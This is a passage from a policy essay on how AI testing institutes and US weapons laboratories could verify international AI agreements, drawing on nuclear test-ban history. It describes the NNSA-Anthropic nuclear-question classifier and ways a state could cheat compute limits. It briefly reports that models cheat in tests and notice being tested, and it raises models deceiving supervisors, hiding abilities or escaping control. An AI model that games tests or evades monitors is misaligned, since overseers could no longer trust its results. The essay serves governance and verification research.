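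Two days later the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not identify the algorithms. The NSA also told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's lattice research.

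*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on Thursday that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned different algorithms from those in Anthropic's research. The British had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He referred questions about who had made it and why the details were secret to the NSA.

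On Saturday, December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there, and they do not affect the new standards. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

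By then knowledge of the discoveries was spread roughly as follows:

| | What they knew | What they told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses, the methods and the models that found them | The weaknesses exist and the new standards are unaffected |
| The NSA | What the companies had disclosed, and possibly more | Which algorithms to stop using, but not whether anyone had broken them |
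| The British cyber agency | What the Americans had passed on | The discovery is new and valid |
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | What it had heard in a briefing | Assume that two common kinds of encryption are affected |
| Most independent cryptographers | Public hints | Guesses, or nothing |

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, inferred from the algorithms the NSA wanted operators to remove that somebody may have found a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet, without a quantum computer. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post in which Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, advised people to assume that RSA, another common method, was affected too. That assumption fits rather badly with the NSA's guidance, which accepted a larger version of RSA as a stopgap. Other experts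 saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still recommended upgrading quickly, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026).

Valsorda may be wrong, but his method was sound, because government advice that is specific enough to follow reveals part of the secret. Outsiders can also learn from what the informed parties do. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the upgrade of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, whereas the British agency kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems. The difference may not mean much, since AI companies are tempting targets and can change their software faster than a government can, but the two organisations that know most about the weaknesses are still hurrying to upgrade.

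### Discovery outside the state

Albert Latter worked out the theory of decoupling at RAND, which was funded largely by government contracts. The government in effect paid for the discovery, had its own people check it, and then decided how long to keep it secret.

In 2026 two companies made the discovery, and the government learned of it because they reported it. The review process in Trump's order might easily have missed it, because the models were unreleased and the order counts its 30 days back from the day a company plans to give a model to its partners. A developer may ask the government to assess a model still under development, but is not required to. If it keeps a powerful model for its own researchers, the review period may never have to begin. The order seems to treat a model as a product, although a model can find a flaw in the world's encryption before anyone outside the company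 has used it.

The NSA was well placed to check what the companies reported. Its mathematicians can work through an attack on a cipher without knowing how a language model produced it. They are less able to judge what the same models might find next, or how soon a Chinese developer's model will find the same attack, because that depends partly on how the companies trained their models. The three agencies said they had assessed the threat "in consultation with these technology companies". Harold Agnew, by contrast, could ask his own designers what a foreign weapons programme was likely to manage. For an arms control agreement, the time until other countries catch up may matter more than the flaw itself, and the government depends on the companies to estimate that time.

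Anthropic and OpenAI appear to have behaved responsibly. But they also sell the technology, and they helped decide what the public would hear about its dangers.

The NSA reads other countries' messages, so a weakness in encryption can be useful to it as long as few people know. Soghoian asks whether the agency had already found these weaknesses and kept quiet, and he recalls Heartbleed, a flaw in common encryption software that came to light in 2014. Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had been exploiting Heartbleed for at least two years, which the agency denied. The government has a process for deciding whether to reveal such flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover flaws in the mathematics. He offers no evidence that the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. If it did, it has now helped to destroy their value by urging operators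 to move to stronger encryption.

The NSA has a clearer conflict of interest over the models themselves, because it will be judging the danger of tools that its own staff want to use. Three days after his order on testing, Trump signed a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". A treaty limiting how well models could hack would make them less useful to the agency, much as a test ban would have hurt Livermore.

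### Evidence the other side cannot see

A secret finding can be valuable to a close ally. Within a day of the American announcement, the prime minister's office said that Britain agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). It isn't clear whether British mathematicians checked the discovery themselves or accepted the American account. The two governments have shared intelligence for decades, so Britain had good reason to take the warning seriously in either case.

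A Chinese official would have good reason to distrust an NSA warning to abandon one set of algorithms for another that American officials recommend. Leaks by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency had secretly put back doors into hardware and encryption standards, so the warning could look like a trick. The warning appears to be true, but nothing the NSA has published would prove that to someone who distrusts the agency.

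The American scientists at Geneva did better in 1959 because they could show their work. The Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory of decoupling, but they would surely have conceded nothing if the Americans had said only that they had secret reasons to think an explosion could be muffled.

Sometimes a government can prove a result without revealing the method. Suppose it has found a way to forge digital signatures, the codes that show who sent a message. It can ask the other side to choose any sentence, then return it with a forged signature. The other side then knows the system is broken, but not how. The cable equipment at the joint nuclear tests of 1988 similarly let through the measurements both sides needed and blocked the signals that would have exposed a bomb's design. But the government can produce a forgery only if the attack is practical, and the weaknesses of December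 2026 may still be too expensive to exploit.

A hacking score is much harder to prove. If the NSA announced that a Chinese model had passed its threshold, China could correctly reply that it had never seen the threshold. The agency could release old test questions once they were no longer sensitive, or the two countries could build a joint test that both intelligence services were willing to disclose. A joint test would probably be easier than the secret one. A model that failed it while performing at full ability would almost certainly fall below the NSA's threshold too, but a pass would not show that a model had reached that threshold.

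Secret findings can also cause problems in domestic politics. Officials can brief senators in secret before a vote on a treaty, but opponents can then hint at what they heard, and the treaty's supporters cannot answer without breaking the law.

The agency could still be very useful to its own side. Several of the men who ran the American system for detecting foreign nuclear tests went to Geneva in 1958 as advisers. NSA specialists could likewise advise in talks on AI, privately warning their negotiators when a proposal left a gap. Inspectors could also use intelligence about a hidden foreign project to decide where to look. Someone outside the agency would have to make the case to the other delegation, with evidence it could test.

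## The nuclear laboratories as testers of AI

Los Alamos and Livermore have sent scientists to argue with foreign delegations since 1958. They have staff with security clearances, guarded buildings, large computers and directors whose advice is protected by law. The US institute has few of these advantages, so some members of Congress want the Energy Department, which owns the laboratories, to test AI models. The laboratories' parent agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), has already helped test models on questions about nuclear weapons, which no company could have done alone. But for most other purposes, the laboratories are customers of the companies they would be evaluating.

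### Company models on classified computers

OpenAI worked with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, under an agreement described in OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. The laboratory moved Venado to a classified network in 2025 and was running OpenAI's o3 there by August (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Scientists from all three weapons laboratories share the machine, and their projects include studying how plutonium ages. Livermore made Anthropic's Claude available to its staff, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

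A physicist who uses o3 every day will learn much about what it gets wrong, but very little about how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI learns how its models handle difficult science. Los Alamos National Laboratory had earlier worked with the company on AI safety and helped assess the reasoning of an older model, o1. The laboratories' knowledge of these models is useful, but it is roughly what a user learns, whereas Harold Agnew's designers knew their warheads from having designed them.

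The companies also want the laboratories' data. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* points out that the laboratories hold decades of scientific records and can produce new data by simulating nuclear reactions or decaying materials, while AI companies are running short of good internet data. Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to work with industry on "transformational artificial intelligence models". Anthropic has proposed that Claude draw on fifty years of the department's research.

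Anthropic made that offer under the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's plan to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, AI and science in a single research platform. The department had chosen nearly 300 projects by July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026). The largest, at $60 million, aims to get nuclear power plants built faster. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, puts the whole programme at $5 billion and reports that Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 projects, including work on fusion and critical minerals. In June NNSA (2026) announced a flight test vehicle that its engineers designed with the help of AI.

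The laboratories use AI as a tool in all this work, so they have an interest in keeping access to it. A treaty that restricted frontier models could slow their research.

### The nuclear question filter

NNSA began testing Claude in a top secret setting in April 2024, as Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported. That October, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run classified safety tests on AI. In November, the US institute formed a task force with the department, its laboratories and several other agencies to test models for dangers to national security. The division of labour made sense because it combined the institute's knowledge of models with the other members' knowledge of weapons.

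The best-documented result of the Energy Department's work came from its partnership with Anthropic. The same physics explains a reactor and a bomb, so a model that refuses every nuclear question is useless to engineering students, and one that answers everything may help a weapons programme. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter, or classifier, that tries to tell the two kinds of conversation apart. It is a separate AI system that reads a conversation and labels it harmless or worrying, much as a spam filter sorts email. The two sides built it in stages:

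1. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information out of Claude.
2. They drew up a list of warning signs that was not too secret to share with the company.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic invented test questions modelled on NNSA's examples, ran them through the classifier and sent back the results. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of questions at more than 300.
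5. NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

They used invented questions because NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to reveal its users' conversations.

The filter caught 94.8% of the dangerous questions, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all questions correctly. Its only errors were therefore missed dangerous questions, which made up 5.2% of the dangerous questions and 3.8% of all questions. This means that about 73% of the test questions (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were dangerous. If there were 300 questions, only about 80 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless questions would still have a 45% chance of flagging none of those 80.

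An error rate of 1% would produce mostly false alarms in real use, because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear matters is innocent. If users held 100,000 harmless conversations and ten dangerous ones, the filter would raise 1,000 false alarms and catch nine or ten real cases. When Anthropic tried the filter on part of Claude's traffic, the filter flagged people who were discussing news of a crisis in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these conversations as harmless. The filter also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending dangerous questions without knowing it was there. Anthropic gave no detection rate for real traffic, and it would struggle to calculate one, because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the filter missed.

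Anthropic could not have drawn up a reliable list of warning signs on its own. Judging whether a question is dangerous requires knowing which step is delaying a foreign bomb programme, or which published account of a weapon is wrong. People who have designed warheads know this, but the law forbids them to explain it to a software company. NNSA had to tell Anthropic enough to build the filter without revealing the reasons behind it. Don Eilers of Los Alamos had faced a similar problem at the joint nuclear tests of 1988.

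### Where the advantage ends

The laboratories' knowledge probably helps with some other weapons too. Los Alamos lists safeguards against biological threats among Venado's uses. But an agreement on AI would also depend on whether a model can deceive its supervisors, hide an ability or improve itself, and the laboratories' test records don't help answer those questions. The companies have the most relevant records, since they observed their models during training.

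The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 specialists that February. They saw a gap in understanding between policymakers, who often don't know what current models can do, and developers, who often don't know how nuclear operations work. The filter succeeded because each side supplied what the other lacked. In a study of deception, the laboratories could supply computers and clearances, but little knowledge that the companies don't already have.

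Nuclear knowledge also lasts longer than knowledge of AI models. The physics of a bomb has not changed since the last American test in 1992, so a good list of warning signs should stay useful for years. But a list of the ways a model might fool its testers could be out of date after the next release.

The *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023), from Senator Luján's office, claimed that the Energy Department had the strongest AI expertise of any federal agency, and that no other agency had the computers and data to build and test advanced systems. This may well have been true, since the US institute did not yet exist. But the claim compared the department only with other agencies, and a tester of frontier models has to keep up with the companies that build them.

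### The Los Alamos proposal

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written by three people at Los Alamos, sets out how the laboratories might catch up. It starts from the premise that AI has upset the timetable that defence planning relies on. A submarine or missile may serve until late in this century, so planners have to guess what science will allow by then. The paper works out how long some recent advances would have taken at the old pace. Predictions of the hardest protein structures improved from about 14% accuracy in 1994 to 32% in 2016, and at that rate would not have reached the level of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than older methods, a gain that faster chips alone would not have delivered until 2045.

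Their second premise is that AI agents can try ideas at a much lower cost than people can. Suppose six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, together come up with one promising way to break a code each year. That idea costs $1.44 million. Generous and his colleagues estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidates for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents, so it is worth making even if it is only about one five-millionth as likely to succeed as the mathematicians' idea. They call this "scientific strip-mining". It works only where answers are easy to check, because otherwise people would have to spend too much time sorting through bad ideas.

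They conclude from this that nobody can predict what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might discover, and that the United States has to run the experiment to find out. They propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing centre where agents would search for new threats and help with the laboratories' other work. A new organisation inside the laboratories would run such experiments, protected from the usual rules and habits. They also want clearer warnings to decision-makers, an isolated machine for studying rogue AI, and teams ready to respond if an AI escapes human control.

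The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 support the second premise fairly well, since the paper had used code-breaking as its example. But unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found those weaknesses. A factory running models that companies had already supplied to the laboratories would probably have found them later, if at all.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. The writers call it a "reasonable guess" that adversaries already use AI agents, or soon will, to produce and assess tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week, but they offer no evidence. Los Alamos' AI office helped pay for the paper, whose main proposed remedy is a very large investment in places like Los Alamos. The writers acknowledge some gaps, including that they have found no satisfactory answer to small groups gaining the power to do great harm.

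The proposal would also complicate arms control. The paper favours international agreements, including rules on attacks against AI infrastructure. But the factory would learn about new weapons by inventing them, and a foreign government could not easily tell this work from a weapons programme. Research on decoupling carried less of this risk, because a way to hide a test is not itself a weapon. The paper also suggests preparing many new means of attack in case AI defeats the existing deterrent, and concedes that this could start an arms race.

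### Bills to put testing in the Energy Department

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would give the Energy Department the legal access the institutes lack. The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have to take part in the department's tests and hand over their code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release a covered system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

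The duty to cooperate appears to begin when a company starts to train a model, so the bill would cover systems that a company keeps for its own researchers. The review process in Trump's June 2026 order could miss these. But the bill's ban depends on whether a developer takes part in testing, not on the test results, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had failed every test. The department would report its findings to the developer and advise Congress on permanent rules within 360 days. Its advice would have to cover ways of managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

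The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which is a short time for a programme that is supposed to build up expertise. The threshold could also become outdated, because changing it takes a new act of Congress. A company that learned to train a dangerous model with fewer operations than the threshold would not be covered by the law.

In March 2026 the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn included a similar programme in a much larger draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the draft would also authorise the US institute by law and set up places to test AI with the national laboratories.

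The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects that the Energy Department would duplicate the institute's work, with 90 days to start and no new money. The criticism is fair for tests of general abilities, because the department would spend its first years learning what the institute already knows. It is less convincing for classified tests of nuclear knowledge. The foundation also calls voluntary testing "a healthy equilibrium", but it wrote that in April, before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and the White House delayed British access to others.

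Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill in September 2026, after AI agents had hacked into public websites. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", they wrote, as quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The Speaker of the House signalled that the House would not act before the election, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. That month two other members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, offered a rival plan to ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced systems and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). A new department would have no weapons work to protect, but it would start without the laboratories' staff or secure buildings.

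### Could the state build its own models?

A government that built frontier models would not need to ask a company for access. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) describes a bill, never enacted, that would have had the department develop advanced AI at $2.4 billion a year for five years. The Federation of American Scientists puts current investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion, so the bill's annual budget was about 0.6% of that. The Federation compares this investment with the Manhattan Project, which it says cost less than $50 billion.

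The laboratories' computers are large by scientific standards. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia superchips, and Livermore's El Capitan has about 44,500 chips of roughly similar speed for AI work. When the AI company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024, it had about 100,000. Each of these chips can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. The time each machine would need to reach the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is then:

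| | Chips | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Venado | 2,560 | About three years |
| El Capitan | 44,500 | About two months |
| Colossus, as it opened in 2024 | 100,000 | About a month |

El Capitan does surprisingly well, but it would have to stop simulating the nuclear stockpile for those two months. Companies have also built much larger sites since 2024. NNSA (2026) expects two more machines for Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, to be fully running in 2027 and 2028.

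Testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one, so the laboratories already have enough for many evaluations. They may soon have a very large data centre nearby. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NNSA chose a company, Amentum, to negotiate a lease for one at its Savannah River site in South Carolina. The data centre would have 2 gigawatts of its own power, enough for more than a million chips of the Colossus generation. As landlord, the government could ask for a share of the computing for public testing as part of the rent.

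Nationalising an existing company would immediately give the state data centres and, if they agreed to stay, trained staff. It would also simplify a treaty in one respect, because a government can make firmer promises about what it owns. But the state would then have a frontier model to protect, and its experts would be in much the same position as Agnew and Batzel when Carter proposed to stop testing. Other countries might also, with some reason, see a nationalised company as a weapons programme.

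### Suppliers and secrets

Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build the Mission and Vision supercomputers with Nvidia's chips. In June 2026 the NNSA opened a cloud service for secret weapons data that it had set up with Amazon (NNSA 2026). The laboratories have always bought computers from private firms, but a firm that sold them a computer in 1978 had little to gain or lose from a test ban. If the laboratories judge frontier models, they will have to report on companies whose products they use every day.

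A dispute in early 2026 showed how quickly such an arrangement can break down. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude to fire weapons without human involvement or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused, and in February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic. The government was now trying to drop NNSA's partner on the nuclear filter, for reasons unrelated to how well the filter worked.

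The other worry is that model weights could be stolen. They would be among the most valuable files the government held, and the Foundation for American Innovation lists past breaches at the Energy Department. Hackers broke into the department's systems 159 times between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence reached NNSA's business networks in 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached the Kansas City plant that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons.

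This is a strong argument against keeping weights on an ordinary office network, but a weaker one against keeping them on an isolated machine. OpenAI has put o3 on a classified computer at Los Alamos, which presumably meant giving the laboratory a copy of its weights. CSIS is more concerned about the less secure systems around such machines, where companies and laboratories share data and a thief can attack the partner with the worst defences. A spy looking for commercial secrets there might seem to be probing the nuclear stockpile, and the American government might respond far more severely than it would to industrial espionage.

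## What an international AI agreement would ask of the institutes

No government has signed an agreement that limits how companies train AI models, so proposals are the best guide to the work that one would create. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping a deal. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten ways to catch a cheat, from satellite photographs to chips that report what they are doing. Together the two papers imply roughly these tasks for a technical authority:

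1. Define the limit. Negotiators need a quantity that both sides can measure, and somebody has to choose it and say when it has gone out of date.
2. Check declared training runs. If a country says that a company trained a model of a certain size, someone has to confirm it.
3. Test declared models. The testers have to find out what a model can do, and make sure that it is the model the other side really uses.
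4. Judge accusations. When satellite pictures or an informant suggest a secret project, ministers will ask how strong the evidence is.
5. Advise the delegation while the text is still open.

The weapons laboratories did some version of all this for nuclear tests. The AI institutes have regular experience only of testing models.

Ideally, an agreement would limit danger directly. Scher and Thiergart imagine states approving a "safety case", a developer's structured argument that a system is safe, but they think the field understands AI safety too poorly for that. They instead propose limiting the amount of computing used in training, which is sometimes a fair guide to how capable a model will be. Test-ban negotiators did much the same in 1960 when they defined their threshold by seismic magnitude.

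### A limit of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose that states must declare every training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as in the earlier estimates for Venado and El Capitan. A developer with n chips then reaches the limit after:

time in seconds = 10²⁶ ÷ (n × 4 × 10¹⁴)

For 100,000 chips this comes to 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The last column below is based on an assumed draw of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling.

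| Chips | Time to reach the limit | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | About 580 days | 7.5 megawatts |
| 10,000 | About 290 days | 15 megawatts |
| 100,000 | About 29 days | 150 megawatts |
| 1,000,000 | About 3 days | 1,500 megawatts |

When Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024, the most powerful models had taken about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of this limit.

The assumed chip speed is based on the chips spending 40% of their theoretical capacity on useful work. If the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, then 100,000 chips running for 29 days could have performed between 0.75 × 10²⁶ and 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the number of days could not tell whether the run had exceeded the threshold. Seismologists had similar trouble with Soviet nuclear tests near the 150-kiloton limit.

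A common rule of thumb gives a second estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with a trillion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 10²⁶ operations. If this estimate and the one from the chips disagree badly, at least one of the declared figures is wrong. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.)

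Somebody also has to decide what counts as part of a training run. A developer could stop at 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, wait a month and carry on. It could also put more of its computing into the later stages of training, where a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training, the initial stage, but accept that agreements may have to cover the later stages and even the everyday running of finished models. An engineer who has trained large models would probably spot these gaps in a draft agreement, which a diplomat would likely miss.

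### Confirming a declaration

Suppose a company declares a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, on 100,000 chips over 35 days. These figures are consistent with each other. To find out whether they are true, an institute would want the items in the table below. The last column is based on what the British and American institutes have said publicly about their access, but their private arrangements may go further.

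| Evidence | What it shows | Who holds it | Can an institute get it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips at the site | The fastest the site could train a model | The site's owner; the chip maker has sales records | Only roughly, from company announcements and satellite pictures |
| Electricity readings | When the chips were busy | The owner and the power company | Not routinely |
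| Logs of the jobs on each chip | Whether the chips were training one model or serving customers | The developer or a cloud company | Apparently not |
| Code, training data and saved copies of the unfinished model | Whether the run happened as declared | The developer | Apparently not |
| The finished model | What it can do | The developer | Yes, from some companies, by voluntary agreement |
| Interviews with engineers | Whether the logs are complete | The staff | Only if staff or their employer agree |

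The institutes can get the finished model, which is the least useful item for working out how the company trained it. Someone with the model's files could count its parameters, but the files don't record how many tokens it was trained on.

The saved copies are much more useful. Developers store the unfinished model at intervals so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. An inspector can take one of these copies, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matches the next copy. Repeating the whole run would be far too expensive, but a sample may be enough. If the copies divide the run into 1,000 stretches and the company faked a tenth of them, an inspector who checks 20 at random has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching at least one fake. Rerunning those 20 stretches would take 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, or about ten weeks on 1,000 chips or one week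 on 10,000.

Deciding where to put those chips is harder. No American or Chinese company will send its code and training data to a building in the other country. The check needs a data centre that both governments trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Confirming the declared run also doesn't rule out a secret one at the same site. Scher and Thiergart propose accounting for enough of the chips' time that too little remains for a violation. Our site has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a run at the limit uses 2.9 million, or 8% of them, so inspectors would have to account for more than 92% of the site's chip time that year. Most of that time may go to work for paying customers, which companies have good reasons not to show anyone. At a site with 10,000 chips, the same run would use 79% of the year's chip time, so accounting for a little over a fifth would be enough.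 The largest sites therefore need by far the closest inspection, and their operators also have the most to hide from competitors.

One proposal would avoid much of this by limiting how chips are connected. Chips that train a model together must constantly send each other corrections to it, while chips answering a customer's question send out only text. Inspectors could require a site to connect its chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else, and then check the cables instead of the code. One such group would take about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing equipment, plus physical access and monitoring. It would not work for a site that has permission to train large models, but it could greatly reduce the number of sites that need the full bookkeeping. An institute could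 test it in its own country now, and the results would be more useful in a negotiation than another benchmark score.

### The wrong model

Testing a declared model would resemble the work the institutes already do, except that the other side may be trying to fool them. A government could hand over a weakened version and keep the real one. Each side's testers and engineers could also try to steal the other side's secrets.

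Scher and Thiergart suggested using a secure area inside the chip that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's sensitive data. The chip could also confirm that the files being tested are the ones the developer uses with its customers. They expected simple versions fairly soon but doubted that existing chips could withstand a determined government.

Even a perfect enclosure guarantees only that the testers have the right model, not that its test results are reliable. The British institute has found that models cheat in its tests and often suspect that they are being tested. The scientists at Geneva did not have this problem, because rock does not behave differently when it is being measured.

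### A run that nobody declared

Wasil and colleagues sort their ten methods by how much help they need from the suspected country. A government acting alone can use satellites to look for heat and cooling equipment, track electricity use, customs records and large payments, and encourage informants. With the suspected country's consent, inspectors can visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers. If chip makers cooperate, chips can report their location or activity.

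The paper also gives a way round each method that needs no consent. A cheat could build a data centre underground and pump the heat into a lake, or put it inside a power station, where nobody would notice its electricity use. It could buy chips through shell companies, make its own or use old ones.

Our example shows how much easier cheating becomes if a developer can train one model across several sites. A single site with 100,000 chips draws 150 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized town, and is hard to hide from an infrared camera. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would draw 7.5 megawatts per site. If communication between the sites caused no delay, together they would reach the limit in the same 29 days. In practice they would take longer, but engineers keep getting better at training models across multiple sites.

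Wasil and colleagues find infrared imaging particularly promising for finding hidden buildings, while Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory. Tracking chips seems the better approach against a government with money and patience. Only a few factories make advanced chips, and a chip that inspectors have counted is hard to divert to a secret project. Inspectors might also verify a chip's location by having it answer signals from servers around the world. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. But someone who extracted the secret key that the chip uses to sign its replies could answer from anywhere.

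Satellite images also cannot show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers, just as seismic readings of a small nuclear test looked much like those of an earthquake. Intelligence agencies would collect most of the evidence, and an institute would have to judge whether it was consistent with permitted use. To do this, the institute would need records of known cases, just as American seismologists needed the true yields of past Soviet tests. It could begin by persuading companies in its own country to let it record the power use of training runs and of ordinary customer traffic. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could reliably expose a state that was trying to disguise them, though they think temporary access to the code would help.

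Most of the methods in their report needed years of research before anyone could use them. They still thought that many agreements could be verified even at short notice, because inspectors walking through data centres can often replace technology that does not exist yet. This is probably right, but relying on inspectors makes the difficulty political. Khrushchev would not accept more than three inspections a year of seismic events in the Soviet Union, and a permanent camera in a leading company's data centre is a much larger request.

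### The network of institutes

The institutes could work on these problems together through an existing organisation, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as the British and American institutes had done.

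The new name describes its work quite well. In one joint exercise, led by Singapore, participants tested whether the safeguards of two open-weight models held up in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round the safeguards. Both an AI model and human speakers of each language graded the answers. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the kind of harm. The AI grader was also less reliable in some languages, so relying on it alone could have produced misleading results.

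This exercise resembles what Shaner and Simonenko did in 1988, when they compared measurements of the same rock before the joint nuclear tests. If two institutes get different scores from the same model, they need to know why before either makes an accusation. But the exercise was an easy case, because anyone could download the models, no company had to give permission, and none of the participants wanted the others to get a wrong answer. The participants came from nine of the ten members, all except the United States, where most of the leading models come from.

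China is not a member of the network, though any serious agreement would have to bind both China and the United States.

### China's counterparts

China has no single body that matches the British institute. The nearest is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of several research organisations. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks of September 2026, also lists the internet regulator, the ministries for industry, science, foreign affairs, state security and public security, the planning commission and the army. All have some claim on AI policy, but none is clearly in charge of judging the risks of frontier models.

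The paper calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds it in the US government too. It describes the US institute as having more expertise in testing frontier models than any other part of the government, but no power over their release. The institute's assessments of Chinese models have sometimes been politicised, which would also make it an awkward partner for Chinese officials. The National Security Agency has more influence, but a spy agency is not an obvious choice for opening talks with China. The Energy Department's weapons experts would be hard to leave out if the talks turned to nuclear or biological dangers.

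American and Chinese officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The Asia Society paper says instead that diplomats and White House generalists ran the channel on both sides, without the bodies that could test a frontier model. On either account, the talks did not bring together technical experts from both countries. Sandia National Laboratories, a weapons laboratory, calls the results "modest" in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Later in 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the channel did not continue after the change of president.

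### The talks of 2026

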